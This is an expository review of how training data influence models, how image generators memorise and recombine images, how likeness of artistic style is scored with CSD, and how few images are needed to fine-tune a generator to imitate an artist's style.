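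### Rare categories and the long tail

In the toy model, a few images have a large influence when nothing else can replace them. Feldman (2019) showed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that good performance can require this kind of dependence.

Feldman's theory concerns classifiers, models that assign labels to pictures. A class such as "bird" contains many subgroups, such as one species seen from below against the sky. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail, so a training set contains many subgroups with exactly one example each. If the other data give no clue to that example's label, the model can label it correctly only by memorising it. Memorising the example helps with new pictures if its subgroup is likely to appear again, but does little if the example is an outlier. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. Because the useful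 examples together make up a substantial part of long-tailed data, achieving the lowest error requires memorising the outliers as well.

Feldman scores how far a training method memorises the label of example $i$ in a dataset $S$ by taking a difference:

$$\text{mem}_i = p_i(S) - p_i(S_{-i})$$

Here $p_i(S)$ is the chance that a model trained on the whole dataset labels the example correctly, and $p_i(S_{-i})$ is the same chance for a model trained without that example. If these are 95% and 10%, the score is 0.85, and Feldman would count a label as memorised if its score is above about 0.5. The score measures an example's influence on the model's answer about that same example, so a high score does not imply that the model could redraw the picture.

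In Feldman's worked example there are 50,000 subgroups, and the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. In a sample of $n=50{,}000$, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. Each of these that a model fails to fit adds at least $0.47/n$ to its expected error. A model that fits none of them has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible error, which is about 15% with ten equal classes.

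Some evidence for the theory comes from differential privacy, a family of training methods that strictly limit how much any single example can affect the model. This keeps influence close to evenly spread. Feldman cites tests in which models trained this way reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, against 99.2% for ordinary training, and 82.7% on photographed house numbers, against 92.8%. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the random noise these methods add.

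Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on image classifiers. Their experiments confirmed it, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), and another team found the same for language. However, *SoK* (2023) points out that some memorised examples have no significant effect on any test example. A learning algorithm cannot tell a mislabelled picture from a useful example of something rare. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of features, which would go beyond what Feldman's theory requires.

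Artists' names fit Feldman's conditions well. The link between a name and a look is arbitrary, so a model can't work out what a little-known illustrator's name should produce from other artists' works. If it responds correctly to the name, it must have learned the link from that illustrator's pictures or from others labelled with the name. But the theory describes what a model needs in order to do well on rare cases, and a generator may do badly on them. A base model that has trained on a typical image about once may never learn the link, in which case a user who fine-tunes it on a few of the illustrator's pictures supplies that link.

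### Measured influence in language models

The distribution of influence has been easiest to study in language models. Grosse and colleagues estimated how much each of millions of training passages influenced particular answers, using models with up to 52 billion weights. In the 22-billion-weight model, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the answer. They would account for 1% if every passage had equal influence. The upper end of the distribution roughly followed a power law, in which extreme values are rare but much larger than typical ones.

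Even the most influential passages had modest effects. On Grosse and colleagues' scale, a score of 1 means that one more copy of the passage would make the model's answer about 2.7 times as likely. No passage scored as high as 1 for any of the eight answers they plotted, and scores above 0.1, a rise of about 10%, were rare. They conclude that the model learned these answers from a great many passages. Influence was therefore very unequal but still widely spread, which contradicts the phrase "tiny and roughly equal". The percentages are rough because they leave out negative influence and cover only part of the training data and some of the network's layers.

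Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found a similar pattern and checked it by retraining. They studied induction heads, small components that let a language model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. In models with 14 to 160 million weights, the top tenth of training samples accounted for up to half of the influence on these components. Removing high-influence samples, at most a tenth of the total, slowed or weakened the components' development, while removing as many random samples made almost no difference. The components still reached about the same strength eventually in both cases, and they developed even when Chen and colleagues blocked a random 95% of the samples during the critical period. Many samples can teach a general skill like this one, so even the most influential are replaceable, but far fewer can teach a model what an artist's name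 refers to.

How concentrated influence looks also depends on which of a model's outputs is being explained. *Small edits, large models* (2026) describes a model trained on 236 documents, some of which contained Wikipedia edits made to promote animal welfare. In each of five training runs, the ten most influential documents for questions about animal welfare all contained such edits. For general questions about the same subjects, documents with these edits had no such advantage.

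Influence looks much more even when researchers consider the model as a whole. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) defines a passage's influence as how far it moved the weights towards their final values. The researchers sorted passages into five equal groups by difficulty. Early and late in training, each group supplied about a fifth of the total influence. In the middle of training, the hardest group supplied about 25% and the easiest about 15%. This is the closest result to an even spread, but each figure averages about 200 passages, which hides differences between individual ones. Late in training, 8 to 10% of passages moved the weights away from their final values. A passage's measured influence also depends on the other passages in the same training step, because the formula includes interactions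 between them.

Influence estimates for individual examples are less reliable than the overall pattern. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested influence functions on cases where the experimenters knew which training data were relevant, and reports that the functions usually gave those data more influence in aggregate. But when the question was about a fact, at most 35% of the ten top-ranked examples were relevant, compared with up to 86% for one grammatical construction. Errors of this size could make influence look more unequal than it is, which is why Chen and colleagues' retraining matters.

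### Copying and recombination in diffusion models

Language models and image generators learn from different losses, and the usual loss of a diffusion model has a surprising consequence. A model that minimised it perfectly on a finite collection could only copy. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain why. Leaving captions aside, the best possible guess at the clean picture behind a noisy picture $x_t$ is a weighted average of all the training images $x_i$:

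$$\hat x_0=\sum_i w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

The weights sum to one, and an image gets more weight the closer it is to the noisy picture. At the start of generation, when $\bar\alpha_t$ is almost zero, the weights are nearly equal, which matches the even-spread view. As the noise falls, the nearest image gains weight and pulls the picture closer, which raises its weight further. By the end, one training image has all the weight, and the model has reproduced it.

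Real generators make new pictures because they fall short of this ideal. Kamb and Ganguli trace the failure to two properties of convolutional networks, an older design that processes pictures through small windows. Each part of the output depends only on nearby pixels, and the network applies the same rule everywhere. The best denoiser with these restrictions averages in the same way as the ideal, but over small patches instead of whole images. Different regions of the output can then match patches from different training images, forming a mosaic. With one all-black and one all-white training image, the unrestricted ideal could produce only those two. A model limited to three-by-three-pixel patches could produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel matches the majority colour of the patch around it.

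The theory predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli gave it the same starting noise as trained networks and compared the resulting pictures on four sets of small images. For the best-predicted type of network, the median $r^2$ was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The theory also reproduced errors such as trousers with three legs, which arise because regions a few pixels apart develop independently late in generation. The fit fell to 0.77 for a network with attention, which lets distant regions affect one another. Pure copying predicted that network's pictures less well, at 0.48. The theory does not directly apply to Stable Diffusion, which has attention, responds to text and works on compressed pictures. The cause of the restriction to nearby pixels is in dispute. In *Locality in image diffusion models emerges from data statistics* (2025), Artem Lukoianov and colleagues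 attribute it to the statistics of the training images.

In a mosaic, only a few training images influence each point, but the picture as a whole can draw on many. A model trained only on one artist's works would build every picture from patches of those works. It could therefore imitate brushwork and line better than composition, since small areas show brushwork and line but not how the whole picture is arranged.

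How soon a network starts to copy its training images depends on how many there are. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained small networks on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale pictures of faces, each 32 pixels square. A network with four million weights made good pictures after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training images. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per training image, so between about steps 100,000 and 300,000, a network trained on 1,000 images makes good pictures without copying. With fewer than about 330 images, copying starts before the pictures are good.

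Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying begins later with larger training sets even when networks see each image equally often, so repetition alone does not explain why small sets lead to copying. They used the whole training set at every step, so that at any given step every network had seen each of its images the same number of times. In their explanation, networks first learn the broad structure that images share, and only much later the fine detail that distinguishes one training image from another. With enough images for its number of weights, a network can no longer learn that detail at all.

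An exemplar set of five or twenty images is far below 330, so a network trained on it from scratch would start copying those images before it learned to generate good new ones. Fine-tuning reduces this risk because it starts from a model that already generates good images and needs only a short run. Textual inversion and low-rank LoRA also limit how much the model can change. DreamBooth still sometimes produces near-copies, which suggests that some risk remains. The figure of 300 steps per image does not carry over to fine-tuning, because it comes from networks that had at most 16 million weights, used no captions, and were trained with a simpler algorithm than most generators use. With Adam, the more usual algorithm, copying began after far fewer steps.

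## How likeness of style is measured

Whether a few pictures are enough to imitate an artist depends on what counts as a good imitation. Imitation experiments produce thousands of images for dozens of artists, too many for people to compare by eye, so researchers usually compute a score for how closely each image matches the artist's style.

### The CSD score

General-purpose networks such as CLIP respond strongly to subject matter. Given a generated image of a dog in the style of Van Gogh, CLIP tends to retrieve other pictures of dogs. In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a network, the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD), to respond to style instead.

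Somepalli and colleagues started with 12 million LAION pictures that an automatic filter had rated as attractive, and searched the captions for the names of artists, media and art movements. After removing duplicates, they had 511,921 images with 3,840 different tags. They then trained CLIP's image network further on these images to give similar vectors to images that share a tag, and to versions of the same image that differ only in size, rotation or mirroring. Training of this kind usually also blurs images and shifts their colours, which teaches a network to ignore those changes. The team left out both steps because colour and texture are part of style.

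The finished network turns any picture into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. The CSD score of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings $x$ and $y$:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common.

Somepalli and colleagues tested the network on about 80,000 works by 1,119 artists from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia. For 65% of the works they looked up, the work that the network rated most similar was by the same artist, compared with 59% for CLIP and less than 0.1% by chance. Most errors were between artists of the same movement. For example, the network confused Monet with Sisley and Loiseau, and Picasso with Braque.

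Somepalli and colleagues also suggested how to interpret the score of a single generated image. For each of 96 artists, they averaged the embeddings of the artist's works. They then compared these averages with images that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had generated from the artists' names. From the results, they hypothesised that a score below 0.5 means the artist's style is absent and one above 0.8 strongly indicates its presence, but they did not test these thresholds. Prompts naming Klimt kept producing versions of *The Kiss*, so a high score may also come from memorisation.

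### When the nearest artist is the wrong one

For a high score to point to one particular artist, that artist's works must at least resemble one another more than they resemble anyone else's. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, tests this with a quantity called the discrimination gap. Let $\mu_{kj}$ be the median CSD score over all pairs of one work by artist $k$ and one by artist $j$, and let $\mu_{kk}$ be the median over pairs of different works by $k$. The gap is

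$$g_k=\mu_{kk}-\max_{j\neq k}\mu_{kj}$$

If the gap is negative, at least one other artist's works are typically closer to $k$'s works than $k$'s works are to one another. Frochte assembled 1,645 public-domain works by 89 artists, with 10 to 27 works each, and found a negative gap for 20 artists. Another 18 had a gap between zero and 0.05.

Isaac Levitan and Ivan Shishkin, for example, both painted Russian landscapes in the nineteenth century. Levitan painted loosely in soft colours, while Shishkin painted trees with botanical precision. The collection has 20 works by Levitan, which form 190 pairs with a median score of 0.289. The median score between a Levitan and a Shishkin is 0.319, so Levitan's gap is 0.289 − 0.319 = −0.030. A Levitan therefore tends to score higher with a Shishkin than with another Levitan. Shishkin's gap is positive because his works resemble one another more closely.

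These figures also cast doubt on the suggested thresholds. Comparing a picture with an artist's average embedding gives higher scores than comparing it with single works. With the average rescaled to length one, an artist's own works score roughly the square root of their mean similarity to one another. For Levitan that is about 0.54, so his real paintings would score only just above the level that is supposed to show his style is absent. To reach 0.8, an artist's works would need a mean similarity of about 0.64. Among the 20 artists with negative gaps, the highest median is 0.584, for the Japanese printmaker Utagawa Hiroshige.

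The proportion of negative gaps is more reliable than the list of names. With so few works per artist, the 95% confidence interval lies below zero for only three of the 20, and Levitan is not among them. The proportion also depends on the collection. Adding an artist can create a closer rival but cannot remove one, and having fewer works per artist makes the medians noisier. With 89 artists and ten works each, three collections gave proportions between 19% and 28%. Frochte's collection contains few recent illustrators, because most of their work is under copyright, so the proportion for the artists who complain most about imitation is unknown.

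Frochte traces negative gaps to three causes:

- Some artists' works form a tight cluster that lies close to many other artists. Goya's works in the collection, all etchings, have a median score of 0.745 with one another, and he is the closest rival of seven artists.
- Some artists used several techniques. Two works by the same artist score 0.496 on average if they share a technique and 0.366 if they do not.
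- Some artists belong to the same tradition, as Levitan and Shishkin do.

CSD's training may contribute to the overlap within traditions, since it pulls together any two pictures that share a tag, such as the name of a movement. But it cannot be the only cause, because Frochte found the same overlap in CLIP and two other networks trained without style labels.

The problem also affects generated images. Frochte chose four artists with clearly positive gaps and four with negative gaps, and had four recent generators, including FLUX 3 and Nano Banana 2, make pictures in their styles. Each prompt named the artist and described the technique and subject of a real work. Frochte then scored each picture against the works of all 89 artists. The intended artist ranked first for 88 of 95 pictures when that artist's gap was positive, and for 1 of 92 when it was negative.

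Of the 24 pictures generated for Levitan, 19 scored highest against Shishkin. This does not show that the generators cannot imitate Levitan, because the real works on which Frochte based the prompts did no better. Among those real works, the right artist ranked first for 23 of 24 in the positive group and 2 of 24 in the negative group.

A positive gap doesn't guarantee a likeness of style either. When Frochte left Goya's name out of the prompt and kept only the technique and subject, all 18 pictures still scored highest against Goya. The only other artists represented mainly by prints in the collection are Piranesi, Posada and the Japanese printmakers, so a top score against Goya may show only that a picture looks like an etching.

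### A partial correction

Frochte's correction lowers the score of pictures that are close to everything. For each picture $x$, let $r(x)$ be its average score with its 15 nearest neighbours in the whole collection. The corrected score of $x$ against an artist's works $A$ is

$$\big[s(x,A)-r(x)\big]+\big[s(x,A)-\bar r_A\big]$$

where $s(x,A)$ is the average CSD score between $x$ and those works, and $\bar r_A$ is the average of $r$ over the works themselves. The method, called cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), comes from research on translating words. As an optional second step, Frochte gives the network larger pictures, 336 pixels square instead of 224, so that it receives finer detail. Neither step requires retraining.

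Frochte tested the correction on pairs of real works by artists whose work had not been used to compute it. The test measured how often a random pair by one artist scores higher than a random pair by two different artists, where guessing gives 0.5. This figure rose from 0.891 to 0.905 with the corrected score alone, and to 0.911 with larger pictures as well, which reduced the wrong comparisons from about 11 in 100 to 9. When the different artists had similar styles, the figure rose from 0.709 to 0.743, so about 26 in 100 comparisons were still wrong.

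The correction did little for the pictures generated from artists' names, where the intended artist now ranked first for 3 of the 92 in the negative group. Its effect on fine-tuned models varied widely. Frochte trained LoRA add-ons for FLUX.1-dev, a 2024 generator, on both artists in three pairs, each including one artist with a negative gap. The exemplar sets were fairly large, from 52 to 120 images. Frochte then generated pictures with the subjects of works held out of training and counted how many scored closer to the right artist than to the other in the pair.

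| Artist with a negative gap | Other artist | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kawanabe Kyōsai | Tōshūsai Sharaku | 0 of 66 | 2 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| Frederic Leighton | John William Godward | 3 of 66 | 0 of 57 | 2 of 57 |
| Isaac Levitan | Ivan Shishkin | 0 of 66 | 9 of 60 | 18 of 60 |

For Sharaku, Godward and Shishkin, every picture from the fine-tuned models was closer to the right artist, even without the correction. Frochte thinks the add-ons captured their artists' palette and brushwork, although the table, taken at face value, would mean that LoRA can imitate Godward perfectly and Leighton not at all. Frochte ran no blind test with human judges. The test covered only three pairs and one fine-tuning recipe, so it shows that the score can fail on fine-tuned models, but not how often.

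### What people can judge

For artists whose gap stays negative, Frochte recommends asking people to compare the pictures with reference works. How reliable the answers are depends on who is asked and what they are asked.

Untrained people are poor at recognising an artist's style. Somepalli and colleagues showed 30 of them a work and asked which of four others was by the same artist. They did worse than CSD and all but one of the other networks tested. Art students did much better on a different test, reported in *The Recognizability of Individual Creative Styles Within and Across Domains* (2013). They matched unfamiliar paintings to famous artists with a hit rate of 0.76, compared with 0.20 for guessing. They also recognised their classmates' work more often than chance. Belke (2009) found evidence that people experienced with art identify a painting by its artist, much as others identify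 an object by its kind.

Even people trained in art cannot always be sure of a painting's style. In *Task-Dependent Eye-Movement Patterns in Viewing Art*, viewers with an art education were better than others at naming a painting's movement, but still not highly accurate. In *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues, 2026), art historians disputed some of WikiArt's style labels and noted that the line between Romanticism and Realism is unclear.

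Naming the artist is also a different task from judging likeness. A person who cannot tell a Levitan from a Shishkin may still see correctly that a generated landscape resembles both. CSD's advantage over untrained people is in naming the artist, which is close to what it was trained to do.

Studies of imitation ask people different questions. In *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026), 30 participants looked at reference works by Picasso, Van Gogh, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio, and then chose the most likely artist for each generated picture. Their choices are easy to score but don't show how good an imitation is, because a picture can look more like a Van Gogh than a Warhol and still be a poor imitation of Van Gogh.

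*Glaze* (2023) tested a tool that alters artworks slightly so that models fine-tuned on them learn the wrong style. Professional artists saw four original works beside four imitations and rated on a five-point scale how well the tool had protected the artist. At least ten people rated each case, which averages out individual quirks. But the ratings also depend on the quality of the generator. When living artists' work had no protection, raters still judged the protection successful about 5% of the time for Stable Diffusion and 32% of the time for DALL·E-mega, a weaker generator.

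*Few-shot multi-token DreamBooth with LoRa for style-consistent character generation* (2025) used a different task for each group of raters. It showed 135 students four reference images and asked which of two cartoon characters "fits better as a new member of the family". Six professional artists instead rated single characters from 1 to 5. Choosing between two pictures is easier for beginners than using a rating scale, which requires a consistent standard. The study also mixed real characters from the set with the generated ones, which shows how highly people rate the real ones. Its question covers the characters' features as well as their style, so the answers do not measure style alone.

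Crowds and experts can reach the same ranking for different reasons. *PrefGen* (2025) asked people which image generator's pictures they preferred, and found that 50 crowd workers favoured the same method as experts did, but by wider margins. It describes crowd workers as more likely to judge quickly, from obvious cues such as colour. If the same holds for likeness of style, a crowd may overrate an imitation that matches the artist's palette but not the drawing. Ordinary buyers' impressions may still matter more than specialists' when judging whether an imitation could replace the artist's work in the market.

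Individual ratings can be very noisy. For *StyleJudge*, Lokesh, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 878 ratings of pictures converted to styles such as watercolour and mosaic. Three members of the project team, none with art training, did the rating, and only one of them rated each picture. In a pilot with 50 other pictures, two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.25, and the sample was too small to rule out zero. If agreement were that low, even a perfect measure of style could reach a correlation of only about 0.5 with one person's ratings. Lokesh and colleagues did not test CSD. They found a correlation of 0.17 for CLIP and a negative one for an older measure of image similarity, though noise in the ratings may partly explain these weak results.

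### How to read the scores in later sections

A comparison of two methods on the same artist is sound if both use the same reference works and prompts, because whatever makes that artist's scores generally high or low then affects both methods equally. If one method scores 0.35 against a set of Levitan's paintings and another scores 0.30, the first method's pictures are closer to those paintings by CSD's measure. But because Levitan's gap is negative, they may be closer only in the way that any Russian landscape would be.

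A high average over many artists does not show that a method imitates each of them faithfully. Frochte notes that published comparisons often depend on differences of two to four percentage points. If a method gains 0.12 on the 20 artists with negative gaps and nothing on the other 69, its average rises by 0.027, which is within that range, but the whole gain could come from moving closer to a tradition or technique. Frochte recommends reporting artists with positive and negative gaps separately. A study with only one reference image per artist cannot do this, because calculating the gap requires at least two.

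Scores for different artists are not directly comparable either. A score of 0.5 would be low for a picture compared with Goya's etchings, which score far higher on average against one another, but very high for a picture compared with Levitan's paintings. It is therefore better to compare a picture's score with what the artist's other works score against the same references than with any fixed threshold. Corrected scores also depend on the whole reference collection, so they cannot be compared between studies that use different collections.

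## Controlled experiments: how few images are enough

Researchers have produced recognisable imitations of a style from a single picture, though most experiments on named artists use about twenty. The number needed depends on the base model, the adaptation method and how closely the style resembles what the model can already produce.

### One image

When a model learns a style from a single image, the image's subject matter leaks into the style especially easily. In *StyleDrop*, Sohn, Ruiz and colleagues (2023) addressed this with detailed captions and a second round of training. They used Muse, a non-diffusion image generator from Google. Muse represents a picture as a grid of codes from a fixed list and learns by filling in codes hidden during training.

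StyleDrop freezes Muse and trains small extra layers, which in the first round add only 230,000 weights to the main network. The picture's caption names both subject and style, as in "A cat in watercolor painting style". The word "cat" can then account for the cat, so the extra layers learn the style. Each round trains on the picture 8,000 times, eight times in each of 1,000 steps.

After this first round, the model reproduced the style well but sometimes copied the subject too. When the exemplar was a picture of a house, a similar house kept appearing in the background. With a picture of a woman, some bananas and bottles came out partly human. Sohn and colleagues therefore had the model generate 64 pictures for each of 30 prompts. A person spent about three minutes choosing ten that had the style without the exemplar's subject, and the researchers then trained a new set of extra layers on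 those ten alone.

The main test covered six styles. Raters saw the exemplar and two generated pictures, and chose the picture that better matched the exemplar's style. Five people judged each of 300 pairs per comparison. The first-round model was compared with DreamBooth, which had adapted Google's Imagen to the same picture. By majority vote, raters preferred the first-round model in 86% of pairs and DreamBooth in 10%. They also preferred the first round to the second for style, by 62% to 30%, so the second round lost some of the style while removing the leaked subject. CLIP similarity to the exemplar shows the same pattern. It was 0.556 when Muse had only a description of the style, 0.705 after the first round and 0.694 after the second. Sohn and colleagues point out that copying the subject also raises this score.

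The second round needed no work by the artist beyond the one image, but a person had to spend a few minutes selecting pictures, judging which features belonged to the style. When CLIP instead selected the pictures that best matched their prompts, this also reduced the leaking, but raters found the style less faithful and preferred the human selection by 61% to 31%.

The number of images needed depends on more than the pretraining data. Muse and Imagen had trained on the same captioned pictures with the same text encoder, but Muse learned a style described as "melting golden 3d rendering" from one picture, while Imagen captured the melting effect only in some outputs. Imagen became consistent after training on ten pictures that Sohn and colleagues had selected from StyleDrop's output. Ten pictures brought no notable improvement when a meaningless string replaced the style description in the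 caption. This comparison rests on example pictures in one style, and Sohn and colleagues do not consider it conclusive.

In another test, a designer made four versions of an illustration, some with a particular change, such as colours shifted from their outlines, gradual shading or sharp corners. Sohn and colleagues adapted Muse to each version separately, with extra rounds of human selection. The generated pictures reproduced the shifted colours, shading or corners of their own exemplar. The base model and style description were the same each time, so these differences must have come from the exemplar and from the person choosing pictures that matched it.

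Most of StyleDrop's styles were techniques with common names, such as watercolour or flat cartoon illustration, and Muse's training data presumably included many examples of them. The results are therefore weaker evidence about imitating an illustrator whose style has no name.

Adaptation to one image has since also worked on a newer, diffusion-type generator. To redraw existing pictures in a new style, Lai and Wang (2026), in *AnyStyle*, trained a LoRA add-on for FLUX on a single picture in 200 steps, which took about three minutes. They tested every combination of 20 style pictures and 20 content pictures. The add-on raised CLIP similarity to the style picture from 57.3 to 68.2. It also raised the match with the prompt from 29.9 to 32.1, which would be unlikely if the model were simply redrawing the style picture. In a survey comparing several methods, 70 people chose AnyStyle's pictures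 most often.

### Three to five images

Standard LoRA training often works poorly with only a few images. In *Ada-adapter*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained add-ons on sets of 5 to 20 images for the same number of steps. The add-ons trained on smaller sets followed both the style and the prompt less well.

Their own method supplements the training with an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into features the generator can use much as it uses words. The encoder comes from IP-Adapter, an existing tool, and has already trained on other pictures. Liu and colleagues assume that the features $f_i$ of each exemplar are the sum of a shared style $s$ and an individual subject $u_i$. Averaging over $N$ exemplars then gives

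$$\bar f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s+u_i)=s+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i$$

Averaging the exemplars' features preserves their shared style, while unrelated subjects tend to cancel out. If the subjects vary independently around zero, what remains of them shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of exemplars, so with five it is still about 45% as large as with one. With five harbour scenes it would hardly shrink at all, because the subject is shared too. Liu and colleagues therefore also weaken the features in the generator layers that mostly carry subject matter. They then use the exemplars to train a LoRA add-on, with the averaged features as an additional input.

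The experiment used SDXL and 16 styles, including flat art, 3D rendering and logo design, with five example images for each style. Every method trained for 100 steps per example and then generated three pictures for each of more than 200 prompts. ArtFID measures how far the results are from the examples, so lower is better. A higher CLIP score means a closer match with the prompt.

| Method | ArtFID | CLIP score |
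|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 10.66 | 23.6 |
| LoRA | 8.73 | 26.7 |
| Textual inversion and LoRA together | 7.35 | 17.5 |
| Ada-Adapter | 5.96 | 24.5 |
| Ada-Adapter with a different image encoder | 5.19 | 24.2 |

LoRA alone matched the prompts best. Liu and colleagues argue that a high CLIP score partly reflects weak stylisation, because their prompts described only the subject and a strongly stylised picture matches such a description less closely. That is plausible, but then neither column shows which pictures are the best imitations, and the paper reports no human ratings.

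They also trained on single images and reported stable results. In one example, the exemplars were cartoon figures with exaggerated limbs. With the encoder's features alone, the generator reproduced the flat colours and textures but drew figures with ordinary proportions. After fine-tuning on the same exemplars, it exaggerated the limbs too.

### About twenty images by one artist

The experiments closest to working artists' complaints test how well a model can imitate a particular artist's style. For *Glaze*, four professional artists each supplied 26 to 34 private works, and the researchers checked that none were in the public collections used to train image generators. They also sampled 30 works by each of 195 historical artists. They used 80% of each artist's works for fine-tuning, or about 21 to 27 works for the living artists and 24 for the historical ones.

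An automatic captioning program described each work, and the researchers added the artist's name, as in "mountain range by Vincent van Gogh". After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning, they generated pictures from the captions of the works they had held back, so the model had to combine the style with scenes that were not in its fine-tuning images.

In a survey, professional artists compared original works by 23 artists with imitations. Of the respondents, 77% considered the imitation successful or very successful, 19% somewhat successful and under 5% unsuccessful. Several said they could see differences on close inspection but doubted that the public would. Nearly all also expected AI imitation to make some artists' jobs less secure, a concern that may have affected their ratings.

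Fine-tuning improved the imitation most for artists who are not widely known. For the painter Nathan Fowkes, for example, prompting with his name gave much weaker results than fine-tuning on his works. This comparison consists of example pictures, without ratings.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, used somewhat fewer images, 18 for each of five historical and five contemporary artists. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 2,000 steps with four pictures per step, so the model trained on each picture about 440 times. They first confirmed that the base model could not imitate any of the contemporary artists' styles when given the artist's name. For Stas Voloshin, who publishes as nulevoy, all the works had appeared online after LAION-5B was released, so the base model cannot have learned his style from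 them.

The ten prompts included subjects that few of the artists would have painted, such as an astronaut riding a horse. Crowd workers compared each picture with samples of the artist's work and rated the imitation of style successful in over 70% of cases.

The figures of 77% and 70% do not measure the effect of having fewer exemplars, because one study asked artists and the other asked crowd workers, about different pictures and different artists. The model behind the 77% is also uncertain. The *Glaze* paper names Stable Diffusion 2.1, but according to Hönig and colleagues, the code they received from its developers used version 1.5. Both teams made these imitations to test ways of altering artworks to protect them, which have proved unreliable.

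### A base model trained without art

The base models in all these experiments were trained on a lot of art, though not always the artist's own. To test whether imitating a style requires this, *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) trained a generator on photographs and then adapted it to individual artists.

Ren and colleagues started from SA-1B, a large public collection of photographs, with captions written by a language model that can process images. A first filter removed pictures whose captions contained words such as "painting", "sketch" or "cubism". A second used CLIP to remove pictures that resembled any of about thirty kinds of art. This left 9.11 million photographs. For comparison, they estimate that more than 191 million images, a third of a collection used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, contain artwork.

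Filtering left some art in the collection. One of the researchers looked through 10,000 random pictures and found art in 71, or 0.7%, down from 3.15% before filtering. At that rate, the whole collection would contain about 65,000 such pictures. Most of the 71 showed sculptures, logos or installations. Three were drawings and none were paintings, although a sample this small could miss a few thousand paintings among nine million pictures. Any remaining paintings would have captions without the obvious art words, which would make it harder for the model to link them to a style. Ren and colleagues also note that photographers make artistic choices about composition and light, which no filter can remove.

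Art could also enter through the model's other components. Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, which was trained on pictures as well as words and may therefore encode what a Van Gogh looks like. Ren and colleagues replaced it with BERT, a language model trained only on text, though that text may have mentioned Van Gogh. They also trained the image-compression network from scratch, using only photographs. Otherwise the design follows Stable Diffusion 1.4.

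#### The adaptation

The exemplars were works by 17 artists, among them Monet, Klimt, Picasso, Pollock, Hokusai and Lichtenstein. Ren and colleagues chose between 9 and 50 works by each, 22 on average, and picked them by hand for a consistent style. They then trained a LoRA add-on for each artist with a two-part loss:

$$L=\lVert \varepsilon_{\theta+\Delta}(x_t,t,c^*)-\varepsilon\rVert^2+w\,\lVert \varepsilon_{\theta+\Delta}(x_t,t,c)-\varepsilon_{\theta}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

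Here $\theta$ stands for the frozen weights of the base model and $\Delta$ for the add-on. The caption $c$ describes what the painting depicts, and $c^*$ is the same caption followed by "in the style of V* art". The first part, the style loss, is the usual error in the noise estimate. It trains the model to denoise the painting when the caption includes the style phrase.

The second part, the content loss, applies when the phrase is missing. It penalises any difference between the adapted model's noise estimate and the original model's. Like DreamBooth's prior-preservation loss, it helps preserve the model's response to ordinary prompts, but it needs no pictures besides the exemplars.

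Ren and colleagues set $w=50$. In a test of restyling existing photographs, the average CSD score was 0.14 without the content loss and 0.29 with it. Values of $w$ from 20 to 100 made little difference. Training ran for 1,000 steps with five pictures per step, so the model used each exemplar about 230 times on average.

#### Results

Ren and colleagues generated pictures from 500 prompts and compared them with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was given only the artist's name as a guide to the style. The adapted photograph model had an average CSD score of 0.34, against 0.22 for Stable Diffusion, but scored somewhat worse on content, at 0.21 against 0.26. In a separate study, crowd workers saw three works by the artist and chose which of two generated pictures matched their style better. They preferred the adapted model in 76.2% of comparisons. The whole study, including other comparisons,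 collected 2,242 answers from 42 people who had passed an attention check.

Both results favour the adapted model partly because of how the comparison was set up. The CSD score compares each picture with the same paintings that the add-on trained on, so copying from them would raise the score. Those paintings also came from a hand-picked, consistent part of each artist's work, while a name such as "Picasso" covers several very different periods. The comparison therefore shows that about twenty chosen pictures can specify a style better than a name can, but not that a model trained on photographs is generally better at art.

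The result reversed when the competitor was StyleAligned, a stronger method that needs no training. It lets the model use features of a reference picture while generating a new one. Stable Diffusion 1.4 with StyleAligned had a CSD score of 0.47, and people preferred the adapted photograph model in only 31.5% of comparisons. In comparisons with real paintings, people chose the adapted model's pictures 17.5% of the time and chose pictures from Stable Diffusion, prompted with the artist's name, 11.1% of the time.

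A further test ran three methods on both base models, using five of the artists and an average of 15 exemplars per artist. StyleID is another method that uses a reference picture without training. The figures are average CSD scores.

| Method | Base model trained on photographs | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA add-on trained on the exemplars | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| StyleAligned, one reference image | 0.12 | 0.43 |
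| StyleID, one reference image | 0.11 | 0.29 |

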